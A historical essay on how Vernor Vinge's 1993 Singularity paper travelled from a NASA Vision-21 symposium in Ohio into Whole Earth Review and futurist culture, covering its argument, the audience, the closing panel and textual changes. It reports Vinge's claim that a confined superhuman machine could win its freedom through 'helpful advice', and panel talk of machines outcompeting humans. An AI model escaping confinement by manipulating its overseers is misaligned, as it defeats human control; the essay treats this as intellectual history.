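# How Vernor Vinge's 1993 Singularity Essay Spread from a NASA Conference to Futurist Culture

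## The author, the essay and the world it entered in 1993

*The Coming Technological Singularity*, subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, is an essay by the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He wrote it for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored in Ohio in March 1993. Vinge predicts that technology will soon produce minds more intelligent than human ones, and that existing ideas about how the world works will then no longer be a guide to the future. He calls this event the Singularity, a term from mathematics and physics for a point at which the usual equations no longer give a usable answer.

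Many people have since treated the essay as the founding statement of singularity thought. *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), an obituary in the science fiction trade magazine *Locus*, credits him with introducing the concept. That credit is a little odd, because Vinge quotes two earlier thinkers in the essay, and one of them had already used the word. Vinge had also written about the subject himself ten years before he took the paper to a meeting of aerospace researchers. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The puzzle is how the conference paper, of all these texts, came to be seen as the founding document.

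### Vinge before the essay

Vinge was born in Wisconsin in 1944. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, then taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University for some thirty years while also writing fiction. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, his first published story was "Apartness", in the June 1965 issue of *New Worlds*. "Bookworm, Run!", which followed in *Analog* in March 1966, is about using computers to raise intelligence, a theme he kept for the rest of his career. He cites the story in the 1993 essay as one of the early signs that people saw what was coming.

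The novella "True Names" (1981) made Vinge's reputation. Its heroes are expert computer users who connect their brains to a worldwide network, which they experience as a landscape of castles and swamps where they are witches and warlocks. They hide their legal identities, their "true names", from a government that would arrest them. Federal agents force one of them to hunt a mysterious newcomer called the Mailman, a runaway artificial intelligence from a military project. To beat it, two of the warlocks merge their minds with the world's computers and briefly become far more than human. The plot already includes two possibilities that Vinge would discuss together in 1993, that a machine could surpass its makers and that people could surpass human limits by merging with machines.

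Computer scientists read the story closely, and in *True Risks?* the historian Janet Abbate traces its influence through several parts of their field. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote an afterword for it in 1983. The designers of Habitat, a multi-player online world that Lucasfilm Games created in 1985, took it as a model and put Vinge's face on the game's currency. Daniel Hillis, inventor of a massively parallel supercomputer called the Connection Machine, recommended it in 1992 to anyone who wanted to know what virtual worlds might be like. New members of the Cypherpunks, a mailing list started in 1992 for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography, were encouraged to read it. By early 1993, Vinge's readers included people who were building networks and arguing about them, as well as science fiction fans.

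Two of Vinge's novels bear directly on the essay. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers who have skipped forward in time find an Earth that the rest of humanity has left behind, which the SF Encyclopedia compares to an abandoned playground. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the galaxy is divided into zones whose physical laws limit how intelligent anything there can become, and superhuman machines exist only in the outer regions. The SF Encyclopedia notes that this leaves room for a story on a human scale. Vinge needed such a device because he had come to think that realistic stories about the far future were nearly impossible to write, for reasons he gives in the essay.

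### The argument of the essay

The abstract opens with a prediction: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence ..."

Vinge sees four ways for this to happen. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any person. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He takes the number of routes as another reason to expect that one will succeed. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and he bases his date on that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gives specific dates: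 "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge argues that the event would be so drastic because progress would keep accelerating. A mind more intelligent than ours would speed up progress in general, including progress in making minds, so each new generation of minds would arrive sooner than the last. He compares this with an earlier jump. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. Humans can run the test in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from the lower animals. He thinks developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

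Vinge's essay cites the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann recalled a conversation about technology carrying the human race towards "some essential singularity". Vinge thinks von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, only very fast, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. The statistician I. J. Good came closer to Vinge's idea in 1965. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than people can, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge objects that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

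Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt the effect early. Once they could set the unknowable millions of years away. Now their most careful extrapolations ran into it soon, like an opaque wall across the future. Vinge expected other people to notice further symptoms as the date came nearer: machines taking over higher and higher kinds of work, and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. When he started writing, he says, an idea could take decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 the lag seemed more like eighteen months. (He adds that he might just be losing his imagination with age.)

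Vinge allows that the Singularity may never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had well-known arguments against thinking machines, and researchers also disagreed about hardware. At a workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, most participants estimated that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought single neurons might compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the brain could be as much as ten billion times more powerful than the computers of the day. If that minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s. People would then have some very powerful computers, but none would ever become aware.

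Vinge argues that if the Singularity can happen, no one can prevent it. Every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also doubts that people could keep a superhuman machine under control. K. Eric Drexler, who wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book on molecular-scale engineering, had proposed confining such machines physically or binding them with rules, so that people could use their results safely. Vinge compares a confined machine to a person locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times slower. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He thinks that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able, and that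 competition would then favour the more dangerous models.

The prisoner in the house is an example of what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, a human-level mind that runs very fast. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would reach even one human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thinks that most speculation deals with the weak form, but that the strong form is a better guide to what the world would be like after the Singularity.

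Vinge warns that the world after the Singularity could be very bad. Humans might go extinct, but he thinks that may not be the most frightening possibility, because a superhuman civilisation might still use minds of about human ability as components in devices or larger minds. Some of these minds might be so single-minded that in our time they would be in a mental hospital. But he says that because people start the process, they have some freedom to choose how it begins.

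This leads him to Intelligence Amplification, or IA, which means reaching superhuman intelligence by joining people to computers and networks instead of building a separate AI. He thinks this is very likely easier, since in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. Some of his proposals are modest, such as letting teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments, or designing office networks so that a group works better than its members would alone. Others are radical, such as giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains are still forming. He thinks the internet is progressing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else does. He had hoped to find that IA was also safer, but admits that he could not show it. One of his informal readers had objected that amplified individuals would make a rather sinister elite, and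 Vinge himself worries that, after millions of years of deadly competition, humans might be less kind than a mind built from scratch.

The last part of the essay imagines the best possible outcome, in which people become their own successors and live as long as they like. Even then, Vinge says, a mind that stayed the same size would after a few thousand years be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. A mind that kept growing would become so large that it might have little sympathy for the one it started as. Strongly superhuman minds could probably also exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and copy or merge parts of themselves. Vinge doubts that even this future would fit our notions of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

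### How a text could travel in 1993

In 1993, papers like this one still circulated mostly on paper. Libraries that collect United States government publications received NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the volume of symposium proceedings, on microfiche. Magazines reprinted what their editors liked, and readers photocopied articles for friends or carried them to conventions. Science-fiction readers were unusually well placed to share articles because their organised community, known as fandom, had its own conventions, amateur magazines, awards and, by then, online groups. Another possible audience was forming around transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond current human biological limits.

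The faster channels ran over computer networks. Krol and Hoffman (1993), in *FYI on "What is the Internet?"*, counted the internet's users in the millions in May 1993, though most were still computer professionals, academics, students and hobbyists. Many read Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups whose messages had passed from computer to computer since 1980. On 11 November 1992, for example, Herb Schilling (1992) used it to publicise the symposium, posting the programme in *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium* from NASA's Lewis Research Center to two groups on computer graphics and one on robotics. He described Vinge as a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and named "True Names" and *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The message's header lists the machines that relayed it, including computers at Ohio State University and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Mailing lists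 served much the same purpose, sending messages by e-mail to subscribers.

Most sites deleted old Usenet messages to save disk space, so a text that was meant to last had to be stored elsewhere. It could be kept in an archive that readers reached by FTP, the File Transfer Protocol. IETF's *How To FTP* (1994), a beginner's guide from the body that publishes internet standards, compares such an archive to a conventional library. Deutsch, Emtage and Marine explain in the guide that anyone could log in as "anonymous", look through the directories and fetch a file. Gopher, developed by a team at the University of Minnesota, added menus to such collections, so a reader could choose a document without knowing its file name. Anklesaria, McCahill and colleagues published the technical description, *The Internet Gopher Protocol*, in March 1993, the month of the symposium.

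The web was still new in 1993. Early that year, the University of Illinois released a first version of Mosaic, a browser that ordinary users could manage. On 30 April, a month after Vinge's talk, CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the web, made the software free. By late 1993, according to CERN's *A short history of the Web*, there were just over 500 known web servers, and the web carried 1 per cent of internet traffic. The rest was remote access, e-mail and file transfer.

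Vinge suspected that computer systems would break down under their own complexity without the Usenet "group mind" to help the people who ran them. He also used the net for the essay. In its list of sources, he asked for help tracing a maxim he remembered as Good's, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", and noted that he had already found several related items through the net.

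## The NASA symposium in Ohio and its proceedings

Vinge wrote the essay for Vision-21, a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland, Ohio. Lewis specialised in propulsion and power, and the group wanted to make room there for ideas too far off to justify an ordinary project. The group is easily confused with *Vision 21*, the agency-wide strategic plan that NASA issued in January 1992.

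### Why the engineers wanted speculation

Marc Millis, who worked on space propulsion at Lewis, sets out the group's reasoning at the front of NASA's proceedings. He starts from a chart adapted from Richard Foster's book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). If you plot a technology's performance against the effort put into it, the line usually makes an S. At first, a lot of work brings little improvement. After a breakthrough, when the technology has shown that it is useful, performance climbs quickly. Eventually the technology nears its physical limits, and further work adds almost nothing. To get past those limits, engineers need a different technology with its own S-curve, as when jets overtook propeller aircraft. Millis points out that nobody invented the steamship by mastering sails and rigging, or the photocopier by mastering carbon paper.

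Millis argues that organisations find it hardest to consider alternatives just when they most need them. By the time a technology yields diminishing returns, the staff are experts in it and would rather refine it or find new uses for it. New technologies have therefore often come from outsiders. Vision-21 was an attempt to let insiders explore some alternatives in informal meetings, where they could discuss half-formed ideas without competing for a budget.

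The group also tried to change how engineers listened. It made a worksheet for its small in-house forums on which listeners wrote what was positive about an idea, then what was interesting, then what was negative, and finally their suggestions. They then gave the sheet to the speaker. Millis admitted that the group could not yet point to any breakthroughs, but he thought the conversations across disciplines were good for the agency.

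Geoffrey Landis, the symposium's technical chairman, worked at Lewis for a contractor, Sverdrup Technology. He complains that researchers were under more pressure than ever to think about the near term, and were hearing that their work had to reach the market within three years or face cancellation. Landis calls products the only known path from a vision to reality, but he wanted people to think past the next generation of hardware as well, and he warns that "visionaries are an endangered species".

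He also explains why a group of aerospace engineers chose computers as its theme. He argues that science advances when people take up new instruments such as the telescope, and that the computer was the outstanding new instrument of the century. He says scientists and engineers who ignored it would become obsolete. He hoped that people from different disciplines would give each other ideas. His example was DNA, whose structure became clear after a physicist and two crystallographers brought X-ray methods into biology.

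The group had already held one symposium, "Space Travel for the Next Millennium", in April 1990. Landis edited the proceedings, which NASA sent to libraries on seven microfiches. In one paper, *Industrializing the Near-Earth Asteroids*, Sercel (1990) speculated about what people might do in space in the second half of the twenty-first century. Haloulakos and Boehmer (1990), from the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, covered nuclear rocket stages, crewed missions to Mars and propulsion for the far future. MacCready (1990) contributed *Speculations About Goals and Challenges in a Millennium of Space Ventures* to a panel discussion. The sponsors therefore had a fair idea of what to expect when the group organised a second meeting.

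### The calls for papers and the programme

The organisers advertised the 1993 meeting on Usenet twice. In the November call, Schilling described an event that would encourage speculative ideas and look for ways to use cyberspace and virtual reality in space propulsion, power and communication. He invited abstracts for poster papers, including unconventional ones, by 15 December. The event would also include a project for Cleveland schoolchildren with a lunar rover robot.

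Chen (1992), in *CONF*, posted a revised call to the group sci.virtual-worlds on 31 December. Jack Chen was the coordinator for the Ohio Aerospace Institute, the symposium's co-sponsor. He added virtual reality to the title, extended the deadline to 15 January and gave the price, which was $120 for people who registered before 15 February and $175 after that. One speaker had changed too. The November list had included Richard Voss, who worked on fractal geometry at IBM. He was now gone, and Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality, had joined. (Both calls misspell the name of another speaker, the roboticist Hans Moravec.)

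Neither call gives the title of any talk. They describe Vinge as a mathematician and novelist but don't mention that he would predict the end of the human era.

In the foreword to the proceedings, the committee says it wanted keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two fields. Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, built robots and had proposed ways to use tethers for transport in orbit. Carol Stoker, of NASA's Ames Research Center, studied Mars and the remote operation of robots. Krueger worked on the art and science of virtual reality. Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist who wrote science fiction. The committee does not say who suggested him. Landis is a likely candidate, because he ran the technical side of the meeting and was himself a science-fiction writer who had attended the Clarion writers' workshop in 1985.

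Vinge's paper opens the section for featured speakers, which also contains papers by the other three keynote speakers and by two Lewis engineers, Jay Horowitz and Lester Nichols. Stoker's paper was much closer to NASA's usual work than Vinge's. She proposed that astronauts on Mars could explore far beyond walking distance by operating robots from their base and seeing through the robots' cameras. Her team had tried the method in Antarctica in 1992, using an underwater vehicle to study a lake under permanent ice.

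The volume also has thirteen contributed papers. Ken Davidian of Lewis described a planned simulator for rocket engines, and a University of Illinois group wrote about fusion power for electric propulsion. Some of the other papers are at least as speculative as Vinge's. Harry Wykes designed a space habitat 1,500 feet across that he thought could support 12,000 people. Scott Galloway, from Thunder Bay in Ontario, wanted to start organising the survey and eventual colonisation of the Milky Way. J. Storrs Hall, who like Moravec had ties to the Extropians, a transhumanist movement, proposed a "utility fog" made of tiny robots. Landis contributed a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if the galaxy has room for so many.

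The proceedings give two different venues for the symposium. The committee's foreword gives the Holiday Inn in Westlake, a suburb of Cleveland. The abstract at the back lists NASA Lewis, and NASA's online record repeats this. The hotel is almost certainly right, since Schilling had already named it in November and the cover of the proceedings also lists Westlake. Whoever wrote the abstract probably used the sponsor's address.

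### Who was there

The printed attendee list has 75 names, including 35 people who worked at NASA Lewis. Another 15 worked elsewhere in NASA, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, or for aerospace contractors, most of them for Sverdrup. The rest came mainly from universities and small companies, or gave only a home address. Ben Delaney came from *CyberEdge Journal*, a publication in Sausalito, California.

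The list is incomplete. It begins with Davidian, so it leaves out everyone whose surname comes earlier in the alphabet, including Sheila Bailey, the general chairman, and John Dalton, the NASA manager who spoke at the banquet. Mary Kovach, who helped run one of the workshops, is also missing. Roughly a fifth of Americans have surnames that begin with A, B or C, so the real attendance may have been closer to ninety.

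At least three people on the list wrote science fiction: Vinge, Landis and Gerald David Nordley. Nordley contributed a short paper on a propulsion concept, and the propulsion workshop notes list his occupation as "Writer". Charles Oberndorf and Astrid Julian, who lived in the Cleveland area and gave no employer, were probably there as writers too, since both names appear on science fiction from that period. Some members of the audience could have told other writers and fans about the talk within days, but the proceedings contain no evidence that they did.

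### How the audience took the talk

Each keynote speaker also held a discussion session. Tim Sarver-Verhey of NASA Lewis took two paragraphs of notes at Vinge's session, on 30 March.

In the first paragraph, Vinge talks with Rob Fisher, an artist at Carnegie Mellon who used computers to design very large sculptures. Fisher thought his work was an example of the human-machine partnership that Vinge had recommended in his talk as a more agreeable way to reach the Singularity. Vinge agreed and described similar work by other people. The second paragraph is about the internet, which Sarver-Verhey and another Lewis employee, Peter Michaels, offered as an example of how closely people already lived with computers. The group then discussed whether society might split, with universities, government and industry depending on networks that most people could not use. Vinge and Michaels replied that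 public access was growing, and pointed to the Cleveland Freenet, a local network.

According to Sarver-Verhey's notes, people in this session took up the part of the essay about Intelligence Amplification. This is understandable, since Fisher and the Lewis engineers already worked with computers every day, and Vinge had just told them that such work was one of the paths to superhuman intelligence. Sarver-Verhey did not record anyone disputing Vinge's dates or asking what would happen to people afterwards, but the notes are only two paragraphs long and cannot cover the whole discussion, so they do not show that nobody was worried.

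The engineers in the propulsion workshop had their own debate about networks that day. They liked the prospect of finding collaborators and sharing data, but thought networks might lead to more talking than thinking and bury useful information in chatter. They asked for software that could search and summarise what was on the networks. Vinge would have counted such tools as steps towards superhuman intelligence, though the engineers' discussion did not depend on that idea.

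The harder questions came up the next day in Moravec's session. Millis, who took the notes, begins from the premise that machines will become more intelligent than their makers, which was predicted to happen between 2030 and 2050. He adds that Vinge had called this point a "Technological Singularity" in his talk. This is the clearest sign in the proceedings that someone in the audience had remembered the term. Millis then asks whether humanity would survive, or whether people would become pets or livestock.

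Moravec's contribution, "Pigs in Cyberspace", is much stranger than Vinge's essay. He expected intelligent machines to spread through space and compete for matter and energy, until every bit of activity in the inhabited universe was a useful computation. He estimated that a human mind, with a simulated body and surroundings, might need about 10¹⁸ bits of storage, so a city of a million such people would need 10²⁴. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the solar system's roughly 10⁵⁶ atoms could hold 10³⁰ of these cities.

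Moravec did not think humans would do well there, even as software. A human mind that needed a simulated body would be like someone in a heavy diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, it would have to replace the body, and then its own ways of thinking, with more efficient programs bought from the AIs, until nothing human was left. He offered one comfort, that superminds might sometimes remember humans in such detail that those humans would be alive again. He thought it almost certain that the present moment was such a memory.

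Millis records that the audience freely challenged these assumptions. Moravec assumed that the machines would go on competing as animals do, but people asked whether machines that were practically immortal and far beyond human understanding would do so. They suggested that a collective mind might get bogged down in its own bureaucracy, or that machines that could give themselves pleasure at will might lose interest in everything else and become harmless. They also wondered whether murder would mean the same thing in a world where people had back-up copies. These are good objections, and the first also has some force against Vinge, who relied on competition to explain why no one could prevent the Singularity. But Vinge was describing competition among humans, and we have better evidence about how humans behave.

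Vinge based his date for the Singularity on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Millis argued that every technology eventually levels off, so one might expect someone at the meeting to have asked about S-curves. The closest recorded question was whether there might be some limit to the intelligence of a machine or group of machines.

### The closing panel

Landis moderated the panel, which included all four keynote speakers, and chose from questions the audience had written down. His transcript appears near the end of the proceedings. The speakers first discussed virtual reality and how convincing it could become. Landis then asked what purpose computers would have once they were smarter than people and factories could produce them.

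Moravec answered that they would compete against each other. Vinge said, "You notice he didn't say competing against us," and Moravec agreed that humans would be out of the competition. He imagined companies automating every job, one after another, from the president to the factory floor. Their taxes would support humans in retirement. Later the companies would move into space and have less and less to do with people.

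Krueger could not see why the machines had to compete. He suspected they would cooperate and stagnate unless someone programmed competition into them. Vinge replied that the first successful robots would probably come from people who had a motive for making them competitive. But he thought their competition might look quite different from competition among animals. Bacteria, for example, exchange genetic material, so they have more in common as a whole than people do.

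Landis next asked how anyone could design something more intelligent than themselves. Vinge thought this was possible only in a weaker sense of "design". He said that people working on the largest software systems already used tools to produce many partial solutions, kept the ones that looked good, and repeated the process. The makers of a machine built this way would not fully understand it, even if it were only as intelligent as a human. Vinge saw no contradiction in this, because parents do not fully understand their children either.

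Moravec had seen something similar in robotics. In the 1970s, researchers wrote vision programs by hand and adjusted a few settings at the end. With about a hundred times more computing power, the best programs now had thousands of settings, and a second program kept adjusting them to improve the results. Nothing in Vinge's essay is this specific about how a machine might outgrow its makers' understanding, and both men were describing methods already in use.

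A member of the audience asked what people would do if they recognised a higher intelligence. Krueger said, "We would kill it." Moravec thought it would beat us, for instance in business. Someone in the audience then objected that the panel kept talking about speed instead of intelligence. The objector said that the first adding machine was faster than a person at one task, and that nobody could recognise a really different kind of intelligence any more than a rose bush can understand the deer eating it. Moravec replied that a practical test, such as the ability to play chess, was enough.

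Stoker's challenge came out of a discussion about money. Landis had asked how to overcome the barriers to new technologies and "get from where we are to where we want to be". Krueger, whose grievance was much the same as Landis's, complained at some length that American managers placed little value on ideas, and said junior researchers should get some funds without having to write proposals. Stoker then returned to the wording of Landis's question and asked where people did want to be. If they were going to build machines within fifty years that would put humans out of business, she said, "is that where we want to be?"

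Krueger answered that he believed in Parkinson's law, that work expands to fill the time available, so he expected people to invent new tasks. But he also said there was momentum, and a competition to reach the place where Stoker did not want to go. Stoker pointed out that, by a definition the panel had used earlier, a more intelligent machine is one that puts you out of business, and said that people were heading for a collision. Krueger replied that people had already conceded many things to animals and machines, from the strength of an ox to mental arithmetic, without minding much. He guessed that they would not be too upset this time.

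Moravec was more cheerful. He argued that civilised life was stressful because people have to deal with far more people than the two hundred or so in a tribe. Robots might let them live like hunter-gatherers again, with the robots providing for them as the land once had. Stoker doubted that hunter-gatherers had much free time, but Krueger and Landis told her that some of them had. She then asked about having infinite free time alongside machines that were more intelligent than you in everything. Moravec said that the machines would become part of the landscape, like any other technology.

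Neither man really answered her. Oxen and calculators each took over one kind of task, but Stoker had asked about machines that were better at all of them. Vinge, who had written that the world after the Singularity could be very bad, does not speak in this part of the transcript, and nobody on the panel uses the word "singularity" at any point. Landis closed by asking each speaker to wish for one technology, and Vinge wished for a cheap way to get cargo into low Earth orbit.

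### The volume in print

NASA dated the proceedings December 1993, nine months after the meeting. The documentation page lists 299 pages, although a stamp on the cover has 274. The abstract describes the speakers' papers as transcripts, but Vinge's is clearly a written paper, with numbered sources and an acknowledgment of two people who had discussed the draft with him. His talk in Westlake may have differed from it.

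NASA published the volume as Conference Publication 10129, and it went to depository libraries on microfiche, sheets of film that can be read only with a special machine. Indexers gave each paper its own number, so a researcher could look up Vinge's separately, but only by knowing it was there. NASA's subject terms for the volume were interdisciplinary science, cyberspace and robotics, and its database files the book under general astronautics. The Energy Department's index, which repeats NASA's abstract, files it under energy conservation. The library record for NASA's microfiche is more helpful because its headings include artificial intelligence as well as space colonies.

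NASA later put the proceedings on its online technical reports server, and Vinge directs readers there in the note at the top of his own copy of the essay. In the same note he mentions a slightly changed version in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, so a magazine for general readers published the essay at about the time NASA finished the proceedings.

A directorate at Lewis sponsored the symposium, NASA paid for Landis's work on it through the Sverdrup contract, and the agency published the proceedings. Vinge could therefore accurately say that he had written the essay for a NASA symposium. But he did not work for NASA, and the committee had invited him to help start a discussion. Nobody from the agency endorses his forecast in the volume, and neither Millis nor Landis mentions superhuman intelligence in his opening remarks. NASA did not have to agree with a paper to publish it,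 and the volume also includes Galloway's plan for colonising the galaxy.

Lewis itself mostly took from Vision-21 a way of handling risky ideas. In 1996 NASA started a small programme to look for spacecraft that would need no propellant or would travel as fast as physics allows. Millis (1998), in *NASA Breakthrough Propulsion Physics Program*, explains that Marshall Space Flight Center turned to Lewis for this partly because of Lewis's experience with Vision-21. He uses the S-curve again to argue that rockets are near their limits. The programme planned to break its distant goals into cheap projects of one to three years, and to count a negative result as progress. By June 1998 it had received only enough money for a first workshop and some websites.

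## The printing in Whole Earth Review

While NASA was preparing its proceedings, Vinge's essay also went to *Whole Earth Review*, a quarterly magazine from Sausalito, California, with a circulation of about 35,000. Perhaps ninety people had attended the symposium, so the magazine gave the essay a far larger audience, with little professional interest in rocketry.

### The magazine and its readers

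The magazine grew out of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which Stewart Brand started in 1968 to recommend books, tools and do-it-yourself equipment, at first mainly to people living on communes. According to a 1994 *Los Angeles Times* profile of Brand, the first major edition sold nearly a million copies and won a National Book Award. Brand then shut the business down to see what would happen if he stopped while it was a big success. In 1974, having found nothing better to do, he started again with a magazine, *CoEvolution Quarterly*, which became *Whole Earth Review* in the mid-1980s.

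Brand looks back on this history in issue 79 of *Whole Earth Review* (Summer 1993). The nonprofit POINT published the magazine without advertisements, so it depended on its readers' money. It had 22,586 subscribers, who paid $27 a year, and a newsstand circulation of 12,888. The number of subscribers hardly changed from year to year.

*Whole Earth Review* published an odd mixture of material. In March 1992, *Whole Earth Review* (1992) offered advice for forest activists alongside "A Witch's Manifesto". But the editors also liked computers and speculative technology. In summer 1986, the magazine had featured Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, which explains a mind as a crowd of simple cooperating parts. In June 1990, *Whole Earth Review* (1990) printed a four-part debate on nanotechnology between Simson Garfinkel and K. Eric Drexler. Vinge's essay argues against Drexler's plan for confining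 superhuman machines. In the fall 1992 issue of *Whole Earth Review* (1992), Steven Levy introduced readers to artificial life. Regular subscribers would not have been surprised by Vinge's subject, though they would have found his conclusion startling.

Many people around the magazine also talked to each other on the WELL (Whole Earth 'Lectronic Link), a conferencing system that Brand helped start in 1985. Members dialled in by modem and typed messages into shared discussions. Howard Rheingold, who edited the magazine in 1993, joined when the WELL was five months old and wrote about virtual communities for the magazine's Winter 1987 issue, as Sherman (2023) recalls in *John Markoff, Whole Earth*. Some articles began as WELL conversations, including "Unthinkable Futures" in the summer 1993 issue, which came from a private discussion in which Kevin Kelly and the musician Brian Eno traded unlikely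 predictions. One of Kelly's was that computer power would stop doubling, which Vinge expected to see if there was not going to be a Singularity.

Kelly had edited *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990. He was now executive editor of *Wired*, a new San Francisco magazine about digital technology, which the summer issue also reviewed. So although *Whole Earth Review* was small, some of its contributors and friends wrote about computers for much larger audiences.

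### Brand's invitation

In a short introduction to Vinge (1993), which the magazine titled *Technological Singularity*, Brand explains how he got the essay. Vinge's idea had "haunted" him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*, the 1986 novel about travellers who find Earth deserted. While guest-editing an issue of the magazine, he invited Vinge to write about his current views. Vinge replied that he had just given a paper on the subject at the symposium in Ohio. He later revised the paper and sent it in.

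By this account, the novel made Brand want an article from Vinge, who had one nearly ready because of the symposium. Brand did not find the essay by reading about the symposium.

Brand guest-edited issue 79, dated 12 June 1993, in place of Rheingold, who was finishing a book on virtual communities. Brand refused to give the issue a theme and collected what he found most interesting in the winter of 1992–93, including a report by Kelly on the Cypherpunks, campaigners for cryptography who recommended "True Names" to new members. The table of contents does not list Vinge's essay, though it would have fitted in well. Vinge spoke in Ohio on 30 and 31 March, so if he answered Brand soon afterwards, he had only a few weeks to revise the paper before the issue went to the printer.

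The fall issue, number 80, also appeared without the essay. It ran in number 81, the Winter 1993 issue, on pages 88 to 95. Brand must have finished the introduction in September or later, because he mentions that *A Fire Upon the Deep* had won the 1993 Hugo Award, which the World Science Fiction Convention presented early that month.

A dispute with the printer put number 81 at risk of delay. Brand had chosen a cartoon from *The Realist*, a satirical magazine, for his summer issue, and the printer in Louisville, Kentucky, refused to print it. In the fall issue of *Whole Earth Review* (1993), Rheingold told readers that he had asked the printer to black out the cartoon and run a notice explaining why. He now wanted a different printer, though this one had been $25,000 a year cheaper than the next-best bidder and the magazine had lost money for many years. He did not know whether he could find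 an affordable replacement in time to distribute number 81 on schedule. The issue came out roughly on schedule, and an electronic copy of Vinge's article dates the issue to 10 December.

The NASA volume is also dated December 1993, so the paper appeared in both places at about the same time. The magazine may have reached its readers first. The shipping list for NASA's microfiche has a number beginning with 94, which suggests that most depository libraries received the volume in 1994.

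### What surrounded the essay

The winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review* opens with a long group of articles and reviews about child abuse and recovered memories. Later pieces include a report on farming in France, the teacher John Taylor Gatto's "We Need Less School, Not More", and a review of *Ivan Illich in Conversation*, a book of interviews with the social critic. Vinge's essay appears in the technology section, which also has a review of a Pentel pencil.

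The magazine gave Vinge quite a lot of room. Reviews of *A Fire Upon the Deep* and of *Across Realtime*, the volume that includes *Marooned in Realtime*, appear on page 95, where the essay ends. On the next page is a companion article, "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition", in which William Calvin, who had a background in brain science, comments on the prospect of artificial brains. Calvin's *CV* (2021) lists a physics degree, a doctorate in physiology and biophysics, and posts in neurological surgery at the University of Washington.

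Brand's introduction, which comes before the essay, gives the idea a slightly different meaning. He writes about the acceleration of technology and an "event horizon" past which everything becomes unrecognisable. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from beyond which no light or information can return. Vinge mentions neither black holes nor event horizons in either version of the essay. The introduction also omits superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the Singularity. Brand's summary is closer to von Neumann's idea, which Vinge understood as ordinary progress going very fast.

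Brand also believed that acceleration was already distorting institutions and expectations, whether or not a singularity lay ahead. This claim is much easier to accept than Vinge's because it doesn't require believing in thinking machines.

### How the magazine text differs from the NASA text

Vinge calls the magazine text "slightly changed", and the argument does keep the same order. Nearly all the changes are cuts. Most are short, but some remove material essential to the argument.

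Whole Earth Review shortened the title to "Technological Singularity", dropping the subtitle about surviving in the post-human era. It also cut the abstract, with its line about the end of the human era, and the question of whether people could guide events to survive. The forecast remains in the body of the article, with the same dates, but it now follows the list of four routes, in a paragraph about computer hardware. Magazine readers got the same prediction in a much less alarming form. The missing abstract is also useful to historians, because anyone who quotes the line about the end of the human era must have taken it from the NASA text or a copy of it.

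Some small wording changes make the prose firmer. "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge of change" became "We are on the edge of change", and "largely" was cut from the statement that the forecast rests "largely on this trend" in hardware. Other edits make the claims more modest. In the NASA text, "most" speculation about superintelligence deals with human-like minds that run fast, but in the magazine text only "many" speculations do. In March Vinge had written that predictions of true technological unemployment were already coming true, but the magazine text puts this in the future.

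The argument about confining a superhuman machine was weakened most in the magazine version. In the NASA text, Vinge answers Drexler with a prisoner who gets free by giving "helpful advice". This directly challenges Drexler's plan, because the advice is both the danger and the reason for having the machine. In the magazine text, the prisoner merely thinks of "a way to escape". That could mean picking the lock, and a reader might reasonably reply that a better lock would prevent it.

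Drexler also seems less worried in the magazine than in the March NASA text, because the magazine version leaves out two of Vinge's remarks about him. One was that Drexler agrees that superhuman machines would threaten the human status quo. The other described his proposal as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

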